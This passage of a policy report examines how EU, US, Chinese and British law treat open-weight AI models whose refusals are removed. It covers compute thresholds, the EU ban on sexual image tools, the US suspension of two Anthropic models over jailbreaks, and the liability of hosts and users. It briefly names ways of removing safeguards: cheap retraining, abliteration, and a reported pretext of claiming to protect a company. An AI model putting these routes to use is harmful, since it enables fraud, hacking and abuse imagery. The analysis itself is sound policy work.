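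These basic duties don't cover what a model refuses. Duties to prevent misuse apply only when a model poses "systemic risk", at which point the open-source exemption no longer applies. The developer must then test the model, including by attacking its safeguards, and reduce any risks it finds. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The law presumes systemic risk if a model was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, but the developer can argue that the model is less capable than this figure suggests. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold as posing systemic risk.

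A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. A model with 8 billion parameters, the most common size among altered models, would need about 7 × 10²³ operations to train on 15 trillion tokens, which is about a fourteenth of the systemic-risk threshold. Its developer therefore has no duty under these rules to check how easily someone could remove the model's refusals.

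Even a very large model can fall below the threshold, because many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. A model with 750 billion parameters that uses 40 billion for each token would need about 7 × 10²⁴ operations to train on 28 trillion tokens. The Commission's power to designate models may therefore matter more for open-weight models than the threshold does.

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. Its AI Office can demand information, get access to a model to test it, require a developer to reduce risks, and ask it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The law firm WSGR puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €200 million, the maximum would be €15 million, because 3% of its turnover is only €6 million.

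The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes technical discussions with developers as the AI Office's "first tool of choice" and formal powers as a fallback. The office may also lack the staff to use those powers widely. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which judged the office's planned staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for this work by 2030.

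Developers that released a model in the EU before 2 August 2025 have longer to comply, until 2 August 2027. Many of the Llama and Qwen models that hobbyists have altered are that old.

A recall is the strongest of these powers, but for open weights it reaches only the developer's own download page and service.

### The new European ban on sexual image tools

Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has also banned AI systems that make intimate images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. EU lawmakers added the ban during negotiations in 2026, and the final text covers pictures, video and sound. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the ban applies to providers of general-purpose AI as well as makers of "nudifier" apps.

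Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a provider breaks the ban by releasing either a system intended for making such material or one that will foreseeably and repeatedly produce it and lacks reasonable safeguards. The regulation includes refusal training, filters and abuse detection among the possible safeguards, so it is one of the few laws under which weak refusals can themselves be an offence.

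Open-weight developers get some leeway. A provider must guard against foreseeable ways round its safeguards, but only those that need no "significant technical modification". Retraining a model to remove its refusals is arguably such a modification, in which case the original developer would not be at fault for releasing the model. If people report that they have got round the safeguards, the developer must take corrective measures that are reasonable given how it distributed the system. Lawmakers mention open-source release as an example of a distribution method. Regulators and courts would have to decide what a developer could reasonably do about copies it no longer controls.

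Penalties are higher than under the general-purpose rules. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, and national authorities can remove a system from the EU market, Euronews (2026) reported. The ban would clearly have applied to a service like Grok, whose owner controlled the model and could change it quickly. But it took effect 11 months after the flood of images from Grok, and it does not cover chatbots that help with weapons, fraud or hacking.

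### Voluntary review in the United States

The American federal government has relied mainly on cooperation. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary review of the most capable models. A developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests of hacking ability. The order expressly gives the government no power to require a licence to develop or publish a model.

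OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies agreed to the resulting framework at the White House on 4 August. The administration did not publish the framework, which was still secret on 13 October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

Open-weight models appear to be exempt from the White House's AI vetting plan. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported the exemption in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, and sources told Nolan (2026) the same in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. The framework reportedly covers closed models that are state-of-the-art and present a national security risk, but one person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials had defined neither term.

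The exemption spares open-weight developers a delay, which could help them catch up, but some fear that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have the government's approval. Nolan also points out that it leaves out the Chinese releases that worry Washington most.

A voluntary review would probably never have covered Chinese models, since a Chinese company is unlikely to hand an unreleased model to an American spy agency. The larger loss is the review of models from American developers such as Amazon and Nvidia, which publish weights and might well have taken part. Review before release is especially valuable for these developers because they cannot correct a model after publishing its weights.

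Critics have attacked the framework from opposite sides. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants enforceable rules, objected that a rulebook known only to technology companies cannot protect the public. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, called it a "de facto licensing regime". Secrecy strengthens both complaints, because nobody outside the arrangement can check how voluntary it is. Representative Lori Trahan is sponsoring the FRONTIER Act, which would move oversight to a civilian framework.

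### State law

California's law SB 53, in force since January 2026, goes further than the federal order. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state, or face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027.

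Neither state exempts open-weight models. But SB 53 lets each developer choose its own safeguards, so a company could publish a framework that accepts the risk that users will remove a model's refusals, and then follow it.

The federal government may try to weaken state AI laws. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* mentions an earlier order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge these laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law.

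### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Ten days after Trump signed the June order, the government showed that it could stop a closed model without a licensing law. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone. It said this was the only way to be sure of complying, presumably because it did not know its users' nationalities.

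The department did not publish the order. Anthropic said officials were concerned about reported jailbreaks, or ways to get past the models' safeguards, which the company considered minor and common to other models. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments", as quoted in The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but a rule against any known jailbreak would stop nearly every release because no model's refusals are perfect.

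Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the directive's probable legal basis. The act lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company that it needs a licence for an activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Officials had often used this power to stop sales of chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers, but they had never applied it to all foreigners.

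While both Anthropic models were offline and the administration debated how to let them return, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 began winning praise in Silicon Valley, Axios reported. Jason Baker of the security company GuidePoint told Axios that hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing how easily they could get past GLM-5.2's refusals. One way was to claim to be protecting a company.

The government restored access in two steps.

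| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 12 June | Commerce orders the suspension, and Anthropic disables both models |
| 26 June | A Commerce letter clears Mythos 5 for selected defenders and infrastructure operators |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

Fortune (2026) reported that the first letter made no change to Fable 5. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the remaining controls after Anthropic added safeguards. MeriTalk describes several weeks of talks about limiting misuse of the models for hacking.

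The order led Anthropic to strengthen its filter within three weeks. But it also cut off American defenders' access to the models, and it worked only because Anthropic controlled every copy. The US government had no comparable way to withdraw GLM-5.2, whose refusals were weaker. A government that judges models by their jailbreaks can therefore remove the better-guarded ones, because those are the ones it is able to withdraw.

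### China's rules apply mainly at home

The Chinese government is the main regulator of Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek. China's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, make companies responsible for what their chatbots tell the public in mainland China. A service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. Banned content includes incitement against the state, violence and pornography.

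These rules cover services offered to people in mainland China. A developer that only publishes model weights for people abroad to download is not offering such a service. A company may therefore run a tightly filtered chatbot in mainland China while its downloadable model does almost anything a foreign user asks.

China could close that gap with export controls, which it is reportedly considering. Uren expects the government to grow uneasy about companies releasing ever more powerful models whose safeguards can be removed. Export controls would be more effective than anything the US could do about the same models, because China can intervene before the developer releases them.

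### People who alter and copy models

In principle, someone who modifies a model can take on a developer's duties under the AI Act. The Commission's guidelines set the threshold at a modification that uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Even then, the duties cover only the modification. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

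Few people who remove safeguards from models come close to that threshold. For the 8-billion-parameter model above, a third of the original compute is about 2.4 × 10²³ operations. Retraining it on 300 million tokens, as researchers did to attack filtered models, would take about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations, or roughly 1/17,000 as much. Abliteration usually takes even less compute.

If nobody knows how much computing power was used to train the original model, the bar is a third of the relevant legal threshold. WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives the thresholds as 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and 10²³ for any other. A hobbyist would remain far below either figure, as would a redistributor who compresses a model with little or no further training.

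The Commission set a high computing threshold so that businesses could adapt models without heavy paperwork. That makes sense for a hospital that trains a model on its own terminology. But computing power is a poor measure of how much an alteration changes a model's safety, since removing the refusals takes so little of it. Lawmakers could add a second test, based on purpose, that imposes duties on anyone who deliberately removes safeguards and publishes the result. They would then have to decide whether to exempt security researchers, and regulators would have to find the people who publish these models, many of whom use pseudonyms.

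### Hosts and inference providers

European law does not require Hugging Face to check every upload. Under the Digital Services Act, a hosting site must let people report illegal content, and it can become liable if it knows about such content and leaves it up. These rules help against a model made to produce child abuse images, but much less against a general chatbot model with no refusals, because the AI Act does not make such a model illegal in itself. Whether such a model stays up depends mostly on the site's own policy.

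America's Take It Down Act of 2025 has a similar limit. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove an intimate image, including one made with AI, within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. The duty covers only the image, so the model that produced it can stay online.

Inference providers are easier to regulate than anonymous uploaders because they have offices, customers and bank accounts. A company that sells a chatbot built on someone else's model has to obey the EU's new ban on sexual image tools, and national authorities will usually supervise the company. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the AI Office has exclusive authority mainly where one company or group made both the model and the product, or where the product is part of a very large platform. A small service running a model with its safety controls removed could therefore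 face more scrutiny in some countries than in others.

The June order and the EU's general-purpose rules do not make inference providers check who their customers are before giving them a model without refusals. A law could require these checks for the largest models. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a similar requirement, that American cloud companies verify the identities of their foreign customers. A law would stop domestic rivals from gaining an advantage by skipping the checks, though some customers would move to providers abroad.

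### Users, and the makers of abusive tools

Criminal law applies whichever chatbot a person uses. Someone who breaks into a network with help from GLM-5.3 commits the same crime as someone who does it unaided. The June order tells the US attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to hack, under existing laws on computer crime, identity fraud and wire fraud. It creates no new offence, and it is still legal to possess a model whose safety controls have been removed.

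The EU's new ban prohibits "deployers" from using any AI system, even a lawful one, to make the banned sexual material. But the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes. A man who makes such images at home for himself would be subject to national criminal law instead.

Britain has gone furthest towards outlawing the tool itself. British law already banned making or possessing sexual images of children, including realistic computer-generated ones. In early 2026, during the Grok scandal, ministers brought into force a law against creating intimate images of adults without their consent, or asking someone else to create them.

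The Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, proposed making it a crime to make, adapt, possess or supply a program or file designed to create sexual images of children, punishable by up to five years in prison. Police could then act when they found such a tool, without having to prove that its owner had made an image. Ministers later promised to ban nudification tools as well.

This approach suits image generators adapted for abuse, because they have few innocent uses. A chatbot stripped of all its refusals is a harder case because it can write a crime novel or a security test as well as a phishing email, and its maker can point to the lawful uses. Britain's Computer Misuse Act already makes it an offence to supply a tool while believing it is likely to be used for hacking. A prosecutor might use that law against someone who advertised a model for ransomware, but would struggle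 against someone who only called it "uncensored".

### Should governments restrict open weights?

The American proposals mostly target Chinese developers. In July 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and the Entity List were both under consideration. The Entity List restricts what others may export to a named company, so listing Moonshot could cut off its supply of American technology. It would not by itself stop an American from downloading Kimi. Sanctions could go further by barring American companies from paying or trading with the developer.

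Some members of Congress have proposed direct limits. Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill in January 2025 to prohibit imports of AI technology from China, which could cover downloads. The No Adversarial AI Act, introduced that June, would keep Chinese models out of federal agencies. Uren cites a source close to the administration, quoted by Axios, who said that leading laboratories or their allies lobby every three to five months for a broader ban on all open weights.

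Security is the best reason for a restriction. A model's release is permanent, so the only sure way to keep a dangerous ability out of circulation is to prevent publication. Supporters of limits on Chinese models also want to protect American developers from distillation and to avoid dependence on a rival state.

Uren opposes an outright ban on foreign models because American companies have good reasons to use them, including their price and their usefulness for security work. A ban would stop law-abiding businesses from using the models but would not stop a criminal gang in another country. Open-weight developers would also lose a market where they can compete with the companies that lobby for the ban.

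A ban on publishing American models would also face a constitutional challenge. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that computer source code is protected speech. A model's weights are long lists of numbers that people don't read, so a court might treat them differently from code, but the government would still have to defend the restriction.

The security argument supports limits on releasing model weights much better than limits on using them. Once an attacker can get the weights anywhere, stopping an American hospital from running them prevents no attacks. A government could instead require developers to test their most capable models with the refusals removed, and to delay publication if the results were bad enough. The requirement would not apply to small models. The United States and China would have to cooperate, because a rule in one country would only move the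 lead in open weights to the other.

### One model, from release to a laptop

An example shows the limits of these laws. A Chinese company publishes a chatbot with 8 billion parameters. An anonymous user modifies it so that it no longer refuses requests, and copies spread to several sites. A man in France downloads one and uses it on his laptop to write phishing emails.

| Who | Duties that still apply | Likely effect |
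|---|---|---|
| Developer in China | EU copyright policy and training-data summary | None on refusals |
| Anonymous modifier | No AI Act duties, because the alteration is far too small | None, unless police can prove help with a crime |
| Hosting sites | Remove illegal content they know about | Little, because the file is probably legal |
| Inference provider | Not involved | None |
| User in France | Criminal law on fraud | Full liability, if someone catches him |

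Only the last duty deals with the phishing, and it applies after the emails are sent. Police would probably find the man through the stolen money or the email accounts he used, as they would if he had written the messages himself.

Authorities would have more options in other versions of the case. If the chatbot were large enough to pose systemic risk, the AI Office could require the developer to test it and reduce the risks, although a company with no assets in Europe might ignore a fine. The man would also need an inference provider or rented machines to run it, so police might have a payment record to follow.

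If the anonymous user had instead altered an image generator to undress real people, the law would apply at almost every step. Publishing the altered generator could break the EU's new ban, and hosts would have a much stronger reason to remove it once someone reported it. The man could be prosecuted for the images he made or shared, depending on national law. Copies would still survive on private computers, but no reputable site or company could openly offer the tool to Europeans.
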